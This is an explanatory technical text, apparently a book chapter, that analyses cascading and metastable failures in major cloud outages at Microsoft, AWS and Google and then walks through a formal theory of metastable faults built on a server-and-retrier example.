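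The servers that failed were gateways, which pass connections from users' devices to services such as Exchange Online. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final account of 20 November, attributes the failures to a latent defect in the gateways' version of Windows that made the servers stop responding under increased load.

The defect came from a fix that Microsoft had written for these gateways. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), said the company began installing the fix in July, spread it worldwide over several weeks and saw no problems for more than three months.

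Lamanna described the fault as lock contention. A software lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. When many tasks need the same lock, they queue for it and use up memory while they wait. A processor with more cores can run more tasks at once, so more of them compete for the lock. The newest and most powerful gateways were therefore the most susceptible. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they had mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores, and different traffic.

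A slow rollout reveals only the faults that appear under the conditions of those weeks, though it is still a sensible precaution. Once this rollout was complete, the servers that would take over from a failed one had the same weakness. Teknófilo's *Por qué cayó Microsoft 365* makes this point about the final report, explaining that redirecting traffic suits an isolated breakdown, not a defect that the reserve servers share.

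### From one server to the next

Microsoft runs two gateway systems, which Lamanna called "independent and heterogeneous", so that many services can switch between them when one has trouble. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, traffic for Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, switched automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online used. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that a routing fault in the eastern United States had made Teams requests time out.

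The switch worked, and the gateway carried both services for about 15 hours. Nearly 14% of its capacity was out of service at the time. If a fleet loses 14% of its capacity, each remaining server has to carry

1 / 0.86 = 1.16

times its usual load. If Teams had added, say, 10% to the total, the figure would have been 1.1 / 0.86, or about 1.28. Microsoft maintains that reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and the daily North American peak were together within normal operating limits, and would not have caused a disruption without the defect.

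The outage began at 16:20 UTC, late in the morning in New York. As gateways stopped responding, traffic management sent their users to other gateways, making those more likely to hit the same defect. In Lamanna's words, "the same amount of load was spread across fewer servers". In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. If a fifth of a fleet had to handle all of the fleet's normal traffic, each server would have to handle five times its usual load.

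Kehoe's figures fit this timing. American complaints began to climb about 70 minutes after the official start and peaked at about 14,000 a minute roughly an hour later.

When North America ran out of capacity, the traffic moved to other regions and spread the disruption there. Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of capacity units, grouped into regions, and these divisions are meant to contain a failure. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* quotes Lamanna as saying that they did not do so "due to a separate issue", which he did not describe. The defect and the extra load explain why North American gateways failed, but his account does not explain why the divisions failed to keep the disruption from reaching other continents.

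### The services that got out

Teams and Microsoft's file storage and sharing services, SharePoint and OneDrive, recovered earlier than Exchange Online by moving their traffic to the other gateway system. Some of their features still failed because they needed data from Exchange Online. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, for example, but Teams had trouble with calendars and with showing who was available.

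Microsoft could not move Exchange Online off the failing gateway. Its preliminary report, as cited in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), gives only "scale reasons" as the explanation. Presumably the second system did not have room for all that email traffic, in which case moving it might have overloaded that system too and taken down Teams.

A second gateway therefore protected only the services whose traffic it had the capacity to handle. Having two gateways also contributed to the outage, because Teams had switched from one to the other that morning as a precaution against a much smaller fault. Failover added load before the outage and spread the failure from server to server, but it later restored Teams.

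### How Microsoft's account changed

In its first, brief explanation on the social network X, Microsoft blamed "an earlier network capacity upgrade" and a recent network change, as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The preliminary report of 15 November and Lamanna's post the next day replaced this explanation with the July defect, the Teams switch and the missing capacity. The final report keeps that outline but differs in some details.

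Lamanna attributed the 14% to an unrelated problem from the previous day, whereas the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. IBTimes UK adds that Microsoft was installing the latest version of the service. The two explanations may partly overlap, because Lamanna also said that routine maintenance would soon return the servers to use. But the difference matters for judging how unlucky Microsoft was, since maintenance happens all the time and an unexpected fault may not recur.

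More importantly, the sources differ on what the 80% refers to. Lamanna, quoted at length in Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*, appears to mean the whole fleet. He says that servers failed "across our fleet" and that more than 80% became unresponsive, without naming a region. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which follows the final report, applies the figure to servers in North America, as does IBTimes UK.

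The narrower figure is better because it comes from the later and fuller investigation. Customers all over the world lost email, but the proportion of gateways that froze elsewhere may have been much lower than four fifths.

Lamanna had presented Teams' switch as part of normal operations, and the final report adds that a routing fault caused it. So the chain of events began with a small failure that automatic failover handled well.

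### Why restarted servers failed again

By 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, Microsoft had established that its problem was a shortage of working servers, not a spike in traffic. The two are easy to confuse because the load on each working server doubles whether demand doubles or half the servers go out of service.

Restarting a frozen gateway got it working only briefly, because users' devices were still trying to connect and the waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it returned.

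The ten-server example shows why bringing servers back one at a time doesn't work. If all ten are down and 850 units of load are waiting, the first server to return receives all 850 and fails. The second then fails the same way. Either at least nine have to return together, or something has to limit the traffic each one receives. If the defect remains and servers freeze above 90, even nine are not enough, because each would receive 94.

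Microsoft's engineers combined the two approaches by taking groups of servers out of service, restoring the old code and then letting traffic back gradually. iTnews reports that they updated large blocks at a time, sometimes more than half a region.

Preparing the repair also took time. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one from July, so engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier behaviour. The company's automated recovery system was not designed for a failure on this scale. According to El Cronista, engineers had to remove each server from service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use.

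Confusion among the engineers probably added to the delay. IBTimes UK reports that Microsoft vice-president Amanda Silver called the response a "fog of war" in internal memos seen by Reuters. Diagnostic data was scattered across several systems, and staff exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats.

El Cronista, Office Watch and Teknófilo between them give these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
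|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway that serves Exchange Online |
| 16:20 | The outage begins |
| 19:20 | Microsoft identifies the loss of servers as the problem |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin installing the repair |
| 11:35 | Availability in Europe returns to normal |
| 14:17 | Outlook on the web returns to normal worldwide |
| 16:10 | Microsoft records the end of the disruption |
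| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Finding the cause and preparing a repair took 15 of the nearly 24 hours. Installing the repair and readmitting the traffic took most of the remaining nine.

Retries helped deliver the email itself. A mail system that cannot deliver a message keeps it and tries again later. Microsoft extended the period for these attempts from 24 to 48 hours. All the queued business email eventually arrived, but some messages to personal mailboxes unused for more than 30 days expired.

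### Was it a metastable failure?

Lamanna called the outage a "cascading failure", and the term clearly fits, since each frozen server made the next more likely to freeze. It is harder to decide whether the outage was also metastable.

A sustaining effect seems to have caused the relapses. At least two of the conditions behind the first failures had eased, since the American working day ended many hours before the outage did and Teams moved its traffic away. Yet restarted servers kept failing under the waiting traffic. The outage also broadly fits the criteria for metastable failure that Huang and colleagues used in their survey. They counted unnoticed bugs among the triggers, so the presence of a bug does not rule out a metastable failure.

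But this bug remained in each gateway after the American peak passed, until engineers replaced the code, so it can explain why the failure continued. Demand did not simply fall either, because people in Asia and then Europe started work as Americans stopped. Kehoe found that complaints in Japan and Britain peaked at around 9 a.m. local time on Friday.

Engineers could have tested the two explanations by restarting the gateways with the defect still in place and then admitting traffic slowly. If the servers had then run normally at their usual load, the backlog must have been what kept them down. They probably would have run normally, given their three months of trouble-free operation. Microsoft's engineers had good reason to repair the code as well, because the next busy morning could have brought the gateways down again. But since they did both, we cannot tell from the recovery which was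 necessary.

In Bronson and colleagues' terms, the July change is best understood as making the system more vulnerable, because it lowered the load at which a server would fail. The Teams traffic, the missing capacity and the morning peak then acted as the trigger. Bronson and colleagues would look for the root cause in the feedback loop, while Microsoft puts the defect first. Microsoft's view depends on its own judgement that the gateways would have coped without the defect, which outsiders can't easily check. The loop still seems to be a large part of the cause, because the defect did no visible harm for three months and would probably have disabled far fewer servers if traffic management had not kept sending them more work.

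The outage is weaker evidence than the Slack case that sound components can make each other fail, because the gateways and the barriers between regions did not work as designed. The Teams switch and the rerouting worked as designed, as Slack's cache controller had.

### What Microsoft plans to change

Microsoft named the repair programme "Code Red". Jason Henderson, who runs the core of Microsoft 365, called the outage the most damaging to customers in Exchange Online's history. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) lists Microsoft's main technical plans, which are to change how it distributes traffic so that failures do not cascade, make its failure zones smaller, divide the gateway's capacity into partitions and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure.

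The company is also working on load shedding, or refusing some requests so that a server can complete the rest. In the ten-server example, eight servers with a load of 850 units could refuse 50 and serve the other 800. About 6% of requests would fail, but if the servers accepted everything, all eight would eventually fail.

Microsoft also wants to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour, and Henderson set the same limit for getting an urgent security fix from detection to safe installation everywhere. In a separate incident, an urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach all servers. A one-hour limit would have made a great difference in November, but it leaves very little time to notice that a fix is faulty. The July change spread over several weeks, which was still not long enough to expose the defect.

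Windows Central seems optimistic in concluding that similar outages should not happen again if Microsoft completes its list of changes. Most of these changes would limit how far a failure spreads, and some other defect could still be present in every server. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) notes that the planned steps run into 2027 and that some have no date yet.

Silver's memo also relayed Lamanna's remark that the component had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". Rerouting had presumably hidden most of them from customers. Each successful reroute was evidence that the gateway could survive losing a few servers, but gave Microsoft little information about what would happen if the servers taking over had the same fault.

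## How do shared dependencies connect services that were built to be separate?

Microsoft had spare gateways in November 2026, but they all contained the same defect. Spare copies can also fail together without being defective, if they all need another service that has stopped. A shared dependency is a component that many services rely on. Typical examples are the systems that look up network addresses, check identities or distribute configuration.

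A failure domain is the set of components that a given fault can take down. The shop's cart and payment services run as separate programs, but if both find their databases through the same address directory, a fault in the directory can stop both.

### What sharing does to the odds

Suppose the shop runs three copies of its payment service, any one of which could handle all the traffic, and each copy is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are down at once is

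0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million, which is about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose all three copies need the same identity service, which is down 0.1% of the time. Whenever it stops, they all stop. Payments are then down at least 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, a thousand times more than before. If each of n copies is down with probability p, and the shared service with probability s, the chance of a complete failure is

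s + (1 − s) × pⁿ.

Adding copies reduces only the second part of the sum:

| Copies | Yearly downtime if the copies are independent | Yearly downtime if all need a service that is down 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 96 hours |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 9.6 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours |
| 4 | 0.3 seconds | 8.8 hours |

Even a small overlap in the causes of failure can make simultaneous outages much more common. Suppose three copies share no service and each is down 1% of the time, but 1% of each copy's downtime has a cause that also stops the other two, such as a faulty release. All three are then down together 0.01% of the time, a hundred times the 0.0001% expected if they failed independently. Operators would struggle to notice an overlap that small before it caused an outage.

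The risk also grows with the number of services that a service depends on. If checkout needs five other services and each is available 99.9% of the time, checkout is unavailable about 0.5% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵), or about 44 hours a year, even if it never fails itself.

### An empty address record

Cloud companies try to keep failures independent by dividing their data centres into regions, such as Northern Virginia or London, and each region into several availability zones. A fault in one zone should leave the others working. But in October 2025, a fault in a single address record disrupted AWS services throughout the Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours.

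The record belonged to DynamoDB, an AWS database that many other AWS services use to store their own data. Programs connect to DynamoDB by name, and DNS, the internet's address directory, translates that name into the numerical addresses of load balancers. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB in each region, too many to update by hand, so it uses programs to update them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how those programs emptied the main record.

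A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan of which ones should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS runs each copy in a different availability zone so that they are independent. Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, two of them interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It made this check only at the start, and then took unusually long to work through the list of addresses.
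2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them to every address.
3. The faster Enactor began deleting plans much older than its own. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan there with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every numerical address from the record and left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan.

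AWS ran three Enactors in separate zones so that updates would continue if one failed, but all three changed the same record. One of them could therefore overwrite a newer plan with an older one, which would have been very unlikely with a single Enactor working through one plan at a time. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program finishes first.

From 11:48 p.m., programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB through that address. AWS reports no fault in the database itself. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia were delayed. Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25. Connections returned over the next 15 minutes, almost three hours after the outage began, as computers discarded their stored copies of the empty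 record.

### Why the trouble lasted until the afternoon

Many AWS services run on EC2, which rents out virtual machines. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer but shares a physical server with others. Programs called DropletWorkflow Managers manage the physical servers. Each program holds a temporary claim, called a lease, on each of its servers. To keep the lease valid, it checks the server every few minutes, and this check depends on DynamoDB.

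While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Virtual machines already running continued normally, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 a.m., the managers began setting up new leases across the region. They had so many to process that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. AWS says the managers had entered "congestive collapse" and could make no progress.

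This fits the definition of a metastable failure, although AWS doesn't use the term. The managers' repeated attempts kept them overloaded after the trigger had gone. The DynamoDB outage had also created an unusual amount of work. The managers normally renew leases that are still valid, but this time they had to replace leases on a huge number of servers.

The engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, they limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the managers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again. EC2's managers took another three hours to recover, about as long as DynamoDB had been unreachable.

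A second backlog then formed in the system that distributes network settings, which a new virtual machine needs before it can communicate with anything. The system had hours of delayed changes to process and began falling behind at 6:21 a.m. EC2 could start machines, but they had no working network connection. Delivery of the settings returned to normal at 10:36 a.m.

AWS gives these periods of disruption, in Pacific time:

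| Service | What it was waiting for | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Its DNS record | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. |
| EC2 (starting new machines) | DynamoDB, then its own backlogs | 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. |
| Network Load Balancer | Network settings for new EC2 machines | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. |
| Lambda, which runs small programs on demand | DynamoDB, then load balancers and EC2 | 11:51 p.m. to 2:15 p.m. |
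| Connect, which runs call centres | DynamoDB, then load balancers and Lambda | 11:56 p.m. to 1:20 p.m. |
| Some clusters of Redshift, a database for analysis | DynamoDB, then EC2 | 11:47 p.m. to 4:05 a.m. on 21 October |

Redshift's automatic repairs slowed its recovery. Some clusters could not renew their credentials during the outage, so the software tried to move them to new EC2 machines. EC2 could not supply the machines, which left the clusters stuck partway through the move and unavailable to customers.

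A defect in Redshift also spread part of the failure to other regions, because Redshift called the identity service in Northern Virginia wherever the customer's data was. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region who signed in with credentials from that service could not run queries, while those who used Redshift's own local accounts were unaffected.

### When two systems disagree about what has failed

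Some of the disruption came from pairs of systems that handled the same event differently. AWS's Support Center, where customers report problems, switched successfully to another region. It then requested each customer's account information from another system. AWS had designed the Support Center to skip this step if the other system did not respond. Instead, that system returned invalid data, and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers until 2:40 a.m.

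The load balancers had a similar problem because their health checks tested new EC2 machines that had not yet received their network settings. The checks failed only because the settings were late, but the load balancers treated the machines as broken and removed them, then restored them when a later check succeeded. The repeated switching put more load on the system that ran the checks, which slowed down and triggered automatic failover between zones, taking still more working capacity out of service.

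For several hours, the automatic failover, which was meant to route traffic around broken equipment, had been removing healthy load balancer nodes from service. Engineers turned it off at 9:36 a.m. All the healthy nodes then came back into service, and the connection errors stopped.

To prevent either problem, one team would have had to anticipate a state that another team's system could produce, such as an answer that arrives but is invalid, or a machine that runs but has no network. Better hardware would not have prevented them, and testing the two systems separately might well have missed them.

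### Blank fields in every region

A Google outage four months earlier began with a mismatch between code and data. Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check that each request is authorised and within the customer's usage limit. Each region has its own copy of Service Control and its own policy database.

On 29 May 2025, Google added a new quota check to the program and released it one region at a time. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, says the faulty code never ran during the rollout because only a new type of policy could trigger it. The code could not handle missing data, and Google had left out a feature flag, a switch that would have let it turn the check on gradually.

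At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, Google inserted a policy with blank fields, in what its first summary describes as an automated update. Quotas apply to a customer's use worldwide, so Google's databases copied the policy to every region within seconds. Each region's copy of Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, then crashed again when it restarted and reread them.

The regional copies of Service Control were separate programs, but they ran the same code and read the same data. Google had released the code cautiously two weeks earlier, but that gave little protection once the data reached every region almost instantly. Google has since said that it will also release such data gradually, with time to detect problems.

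The engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. Google had built an emergency switch to turn off the new check, and the engineers had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes. The smaller regions began to recover first.

In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, the recovery overloaded a database because many copies of Service Control restarted at the same time and all read from it. Google had not programmed them to wait for random, increasing intervals before trying again. Engineers had to limit how fast the copies restarted and send some of the traffic to other databases. Recovery in this region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

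Google's earlier summary (2025) gives a total of three hours, from 10:49 a.m. to 1:49 p.m., with every region except us-central1 back by 12:48 p.m. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), which preserves Google's running updates, shows that Vertex AI Online Prediction, which customers use to run AI models, was the last product to recover, at 6:18 p.m. The longer period better reflects how long customers could notice a problem, while the three hours cover the main failure.

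Pingoru lists more than 70 affected Google Cloud products, as well as Gmail, Google Docs and other office services. As at AWS, virtual machines that were already running were not affected. Both outages largely involved failures in the control plane, the software that authorises, starts and changes resources. A company could manage without it for a few hours if it didn't need to change anything, but failover usually requires changes.

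The outage also took down the system Google uses to report outages. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers' own monitoring also ran on Google Cloud, so they received no warning.

### Customers who never chose Google

Ventrata reported on its status page that it had trouble with web orders and payments that day. GitLab, which hosts software projects, recorded nearly three hours of disruption in its *Incident Review* (2025). Both companies knew they used Google Cloud.

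Cloudflare runs a network that many websites use for security and faster loading. Several of its products depend on a storage service called Workers KV for configuration and for checking who may sign in. Cloudflare (2025) explains that an outside cloud provider, presumably Google, held part of that service's data. When the provider had an outage, Cloudflare's affected services went down worldwide for 2 hours and 28 minutes. Even a website that had no contract with Google could have lost its login page.

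AI services can share components in the same way. Google offers several Gemini models through Vertex AI, and all of them use the same safety filter. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a faulty configuration change disrupted this filter in February 2026. Error rates rose for every Gemini model on the platform, and the problem lasted 1 hour and 58 minutes. A customer who switched from one Gemini model to another when requests failed would have gained little.

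### One zone without power

The Google Cloud outage in London on 20 October 2026 began with a physical fault, the kind that zones contain best. At 6:53 a.m. local time, a cable failed outside a data centre that hosts one of the three zones in Google's London region. The data centre's power supply had enough duplicate equipment that the fault should have gone unnoticed.

Two separate feeds normally supply the site, and either can carry the whole load. One was down for repairs, and the failed cable belonged to the other. Diesel generators should then have started while batteries carried the load for about five minutes. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, decide when to start the generators.

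Neither controller started them. The sensors were on the utility's side of an open switch, where the feed under repair still had voltage, so the controllers registered a working supply even though no power from it could reach the building. Both controllers ran the same logic and used the same sensors, so the standby failed in the same way as the active one. The controllers also blocked the staff's attempt to switch supplies remotely. The batteries ran out at about 7:00, before the staff could connect a third supply.

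Power returned to the data halls at 8:20, but the sudden loss had left many storage devices needing repair. Engineers began readmitting traffic at 11:45. By 1:08 p.m., more than 99% of the virtual machines were healthy. Google Cloud says the main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes.

Only one zone in Google's London region lost power, and Google found no effect outside the region, but the other two zones also had trouble. Traffic and workloads moved to them from the failed zone and used up their spare capacity. Microsoft's gateways overloaded each other in a similar way a few weeks later. Some control software in the working zones also kept calling components in the zone without power and waited for those calls to time out.

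How well a service coped depended on how it was built:

| Google service | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bigtable, a database, for customers with copies in several zones | Switched to healthy copies as planned |
| Dataflow, which processes data | Sent new batch jobs to other zones within about a minute |
| AlloyDB, a database, for customers with regional protection | Began some failovers up to 95 minutes late |
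| BigQuery, which analyses large data sets | Delays and errors for about five hours, mostly for customers assigned to the failed zone |
| Apigee X, which manages requests between programs | Errors for 7 hours and 19 minutes |

Apigee X keeps three copies of its data and needs a majority of them to be available, so it can survive the loss of a zone if each copy is in a different zone. But a scheduling error had put two of the three copies in the zone that lost power, so the outage left it without a majority.

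The intended layout loses its majority only when two zones are down at once. If each zone is down 0.1% of the time and the zones fail independently, that happens about 0.0003% of the time (3 × 0.001²). With two copies in one zone, losing that zone is enough, so the majority is lost 0.1% of the time, more than 300 times as often. When all the zones are up, the two layouts work equally well. Google has since checked the rest of its Apigee systems for the same error and added an alert for it.

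Of these three, the London outage is the best evidence that boundaries can hold. Two of the services in the table worked roughly as designed, and customers in other regions could keep working. The boundary worked less well where services shared spare capacity, control software or, for Apigee X, the zone itself.

Customers who kept everything in the failed zone benefited little from the other zones still having power. Google regards their loss as within the design, because customers must arrange their own failover for virtual machines in a single zone. Some had done so, but their failover did not work because the other zones lacked capacity or copying the storage proved difficult.

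The public consequences were large for a fault in one building. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and HSBC also reported problems, and the outage affected the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales. Two British financial regulators asked Google for more information.

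Scott Dawson, who heads the payments company DECTA UK, asked in ITPro how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. A bank's own contracts may not show which companies its suppliers depend on. If two payment companies are each down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, the bank might expect both to be down at once only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But one power cut can take both down for six hours if they run in the same London zone.

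## How can components that are each stable form an unstable system?

During the AWS outage of October 2025, load balancers repeatedly removed and restored machines that were waiting for their network settings. Two programs can also work against each other when both have correct information and nothing is late. Ford's *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) gives a hypothetical example in which a customer's load balancer checks each server's response times once a minute and sends more traffic to the less busy servers. Unknown to the customer, the company that owns the servers runs a program that saves power by adjusting each processor's speed to its load.

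When a server gets busy, the load balancer moves work away from it while the power-management program speeds it up. Either correction might have been enough, but together they leave the server fast and with little to do. The load balancer then sends it more work while the power-management program slows it down, and it is soon overloaded again. Each program would stabilize if the other stopped making changes.

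Computer scientists call a system self-stabilizing if it returns to a good state from any starting point and stays there until something disturbs it. Dijkstra introduced the idea in 1974. In an email, Lynch (2002) pointed out that a data server and its client can each be self-stabilizing while the pair is not, because the server may give the client incorrect results.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) develop this observation into a theory of metastable failure. They argue that such failures come from a metastable fault, which is a cycle of components that each stabilize on their own but can destabilize one another. Huang and colleagues had classified the failures by what triggers and sustains an overload, which the newer paper compares to treating a fever instead of the virus. The comparison is a little unfair to earlier work, since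 Bronson and colleagues had already called the feedback loop the root cause. The theory mainly adds a test for which loops can be dangerous and an account of failures that do not look like overload.

### A server and a retrier

The paper's main example has two components, a server and a retrier, and runs in steps. The server can process 35 requests a step, in order of arrival. The retrier represents all the clients. It passes on 30 new requests a step and keeps a list of those still unanswered. It sends a new copy of each unanswered request every four steps until an answer arrives, and it accepts late answers.

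The theory uses a potential function, f, to measure how far a component is from a good state, and so whether it is recovering. The function is zero when the component is in a good state and positive otherwise, and the component's own actions must never increase it.

For the server, a good state is one in which it can clear its queue in a single step. If Q is the number of requests in the queue, then

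f₁ = max(0, Q − 35).

The queue length itself would not work as a potential, because new requests keep arriving and it would never stay at zero.

The retrier's potential depends on P, the number of unanswered requests:

f₂ = max(0, P − 20).

The paper gives the threshold as (capacity − load) × timeout, or (35 − 30) × 4 = 20, without deriving it. The number makes sense as a count of requests left over from earlier steps. If 20 of them each produce a copy every four steps, the server receives five copies a step, which equals its spare capacity. With more than 20, new requests and copies together exceed its capacity.

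A component is stabilizing if its potential falls to zero and stays there whenever its surroundings behave well enough. The paper writes this as

E ⇝⁺ f = 0,

where E is a condition on the environment, meaning everything outside the component. As long as E holds, f eventually reaches zero and remains there.

| | Server | Retrier |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | It can clear its queue in one step | Only recent requests are unanswered |
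| What it needs from outside | Fewer than 35 requests and copies a step | More useful answers than new requests each step |
| How it can disturb the other | By answering copies of requests it has already answered | By sending copies to a server with a long queue |

Suppose the server has 335 requests in its queue and receives 30 a step, with no copies. The queue shrinks by five a step, so f₁ reaches zero after 60 steps. If the retrier has 320 unanswered requests and receives 35 useful answers a step, its list also shrinks by five a step, and f₂ reaches zero after 60 steps. Each component can recover from a large disturbance if the other works normally.

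### Why the pair fails after a long surge

Suppose new requests double to 60 a step. The server falls behind by 25 a step, so after four steps it has a backlog of 100. If the surge ends then, a new request waits about three steps, which is less than the timeout, so the retrier sends no copies. The backlog shrinks by five a step and is gone after 20 steps.

If the surge lasts ten steps instead, the backlog is at least 250 requests. A new request then waits more than seven steps, so the retrier sends at least one copy of it before the server answers. Demand returns to 30 requests a step after the surge, but with the copies the server soon receives at least 60 a step, and its queue keeps growing.

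The server still processes 35 requests a step, but once the copies reach the front of the queue, only about half of its answers, or about 17 a step, are useful. Because 30 new requests arrive each step, the retrier's list grows too. Longer waits lead to more copies, which make even fewer of the answers useful. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found the same two outcomes in simulations, where the system recovered after a short surge, but after a longer one the list of unanswered requests kept growing and goodput collapsed.

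In the earlier examples, a server wasted work on clients that had stopped waiting. Here the clients wait as long as necessary, and all the waste comes from duplicates. According to the paper, limiting the number of retries would not remove the danger.

The server now receives more requests than it can process, and the retrier gets too few useful answers. Each component prevents the condition that the other needs to recover. *Metastability as a failed conditional discharge of rely-guarantee composition*, an article on the blog Metadata, gives a similar explanation using a separate model of the same pair. In that account, the failure begins when a shock pushes the system outside the conditions under which each component can rely on the other.

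### Serving new requests first

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that, at least in this example, changing the order of the work is a better remedy for a retry storm than the usual one of rejecting some requests. The server could keep new requests and retries in separate queues and process retries only when it has spare capacity.

After the ten-step surge, the first queue holds 250 requests that the server has never answered. The server processes 35 of them each step, and all 35 answers are useful. Since 30 new requests arrive each step, the queue shrinks by five a step and is empty after 50 steps. By then the server has answered every original request, so the retrier stops sending copies. Hundreds of old copies may remain in the second queue, but the server can process them with its spare capacity without delaying new requests.

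The retrier still sends the same number of copies for a given wait, and the server is no faster. The only change is that copies no longer delay requests the server has never answered.

Exponential backoff also removes the failure in the model. The retrier waits longer before sending each new copy, until the pauses are long enough for the server to clear its backlog. The paper recommends the two queues over backoff because the longer pauses add delay.

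The two-queue method works only if the server can recognise a copy. When a customer refreshes a slow page, the repeat request looks new, so it would join the wrong queue. The model also assumes that no message gets lost. If an original request never arrives, the server receives only the copy, which has to wait behind all the new requests.

### From a loop to a fault

Some pairs of components could never work together, however good the conditions. The theory excludes them by requiring compatibility. Components are compatible if there is some environment E in which each one recovers once the components that affect it have recovered. For component i, this means

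(E and fⱼ = 0 for every component j that affects i) ⇝⁺ fᵢ = 0.

The paper checks this for the server and retrier by supposing that customers stop sending requests. The server then empties its queue and answers everything on the retrier's list. But the failure happens at the ordinary load of 30 requests a step, so the components also need to be compatible at that load. They seem to be, since a server with a short queue answers before the timeout, and a retrier that sends few copies leaves the server enough capacity.

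Compatibility doesn't guarantee recovery, because each component may be waiting for the other to recover first. The theory therefore looks at individual actions. An action by one component is destabilizing for another if, in some compatible environment, it can raise the other's potential from zero or fail to lower it when it is positive. In symbols, with f₂ for the potential before the action and f₂′ for the potential after it, either

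f₂′ > f₂ = 0 or f₂′ ≥ f₂ > 0.

Sending copies of requests to an overloaded server is destabilizing because it never shortens the queue and may lengthen it. Processing requests can also be destabilizing, because the retrier's list gets no shorter when the server spends a step answering copies of requests it has already answered.

You can find a metastable fault by drawing an arrow from each component to every component it affects, then keeping only the arrows that represent destabilizing actions. If the remaining arrows form a closed loop, the system has a fault. The retrier and the server form a two-component loop.

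A metastable failure is defined separately from a fault. A system has a metastable failure if, in some compatible environment, at least one potential can keep returning to a positive value forever. The potential need not stay positive, so the definition covers systems that oscillate as well as ones that stay overloaded.

A fault does not always lead to a failure. With two queues, the loop remains because the retrier can still lengthen the server's queue and the server can still spend time on useless copies, but the system recovers from every surge. The outcome depends on the order in which useful and harmful actions take effect. Farahbakhsh and colleagues use "scheduler" for everything that affects this order, including queues, timers and the operating system.

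### The theorem and its proof

The paper's theorem is that a composition of compatible, stabilizing components can have a metastable failure only if it has a metastable fault. The proof establishes the equivalent claim that a system without such a fault always recovers in a compatible environment.

The proof is by induction on the number of components. A single component recovers by definition, because nothing else in the system can disturb it. Now suppose there are several components and no loop of destabilizing actions. Then there must be at least one component that no other component destabilizes. If every component had another destabilizing it, you could trace these actions backwards from one component to the next. Because the number of components is finite, you would eventually revisit one, which would complete a loop.

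The other components' actions can only lower the safe component's potential or, once it is zero, keep it there, and the component's own actions never raise it. The potential therefore falls to zero and stays there. The component then counts as part of the well-behaved environment for the others. The remaining system is smaller and also has no loop, so the same argument can be repeated until every component has recovered.

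*Modeling Metastability*, the 2025 paper by Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and four colleagues, had already shown that a metastable state requires a feedback loop. In its first example, a server handles three requests per round, and requests start to time out when more than four are waiting. A burst of ten leaves the system stuck even if nobody sends another request, because each round the server completes three requests and the timeouts add three copies. An ordinary queue also has a feedback loop, because its length depends on its length a moment earlier, but it has no metastable state. The 2026 theorem narrows the search to loops of destabilizing actions.

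The proof depends on several assumptions:

- When components act at the same moment, the result must be the same as if they had acted one after another in some order. Computer scientists call such actions serializable.
- Every component must keep acting, and in every step at least one of the components that affect it must act.
- A potential that keeps falling must reach zero. This is true of whole numbers, such as queue lengths. But the definition allows any non-negative number, and a potential that goes 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on falls forever without reaching zero.

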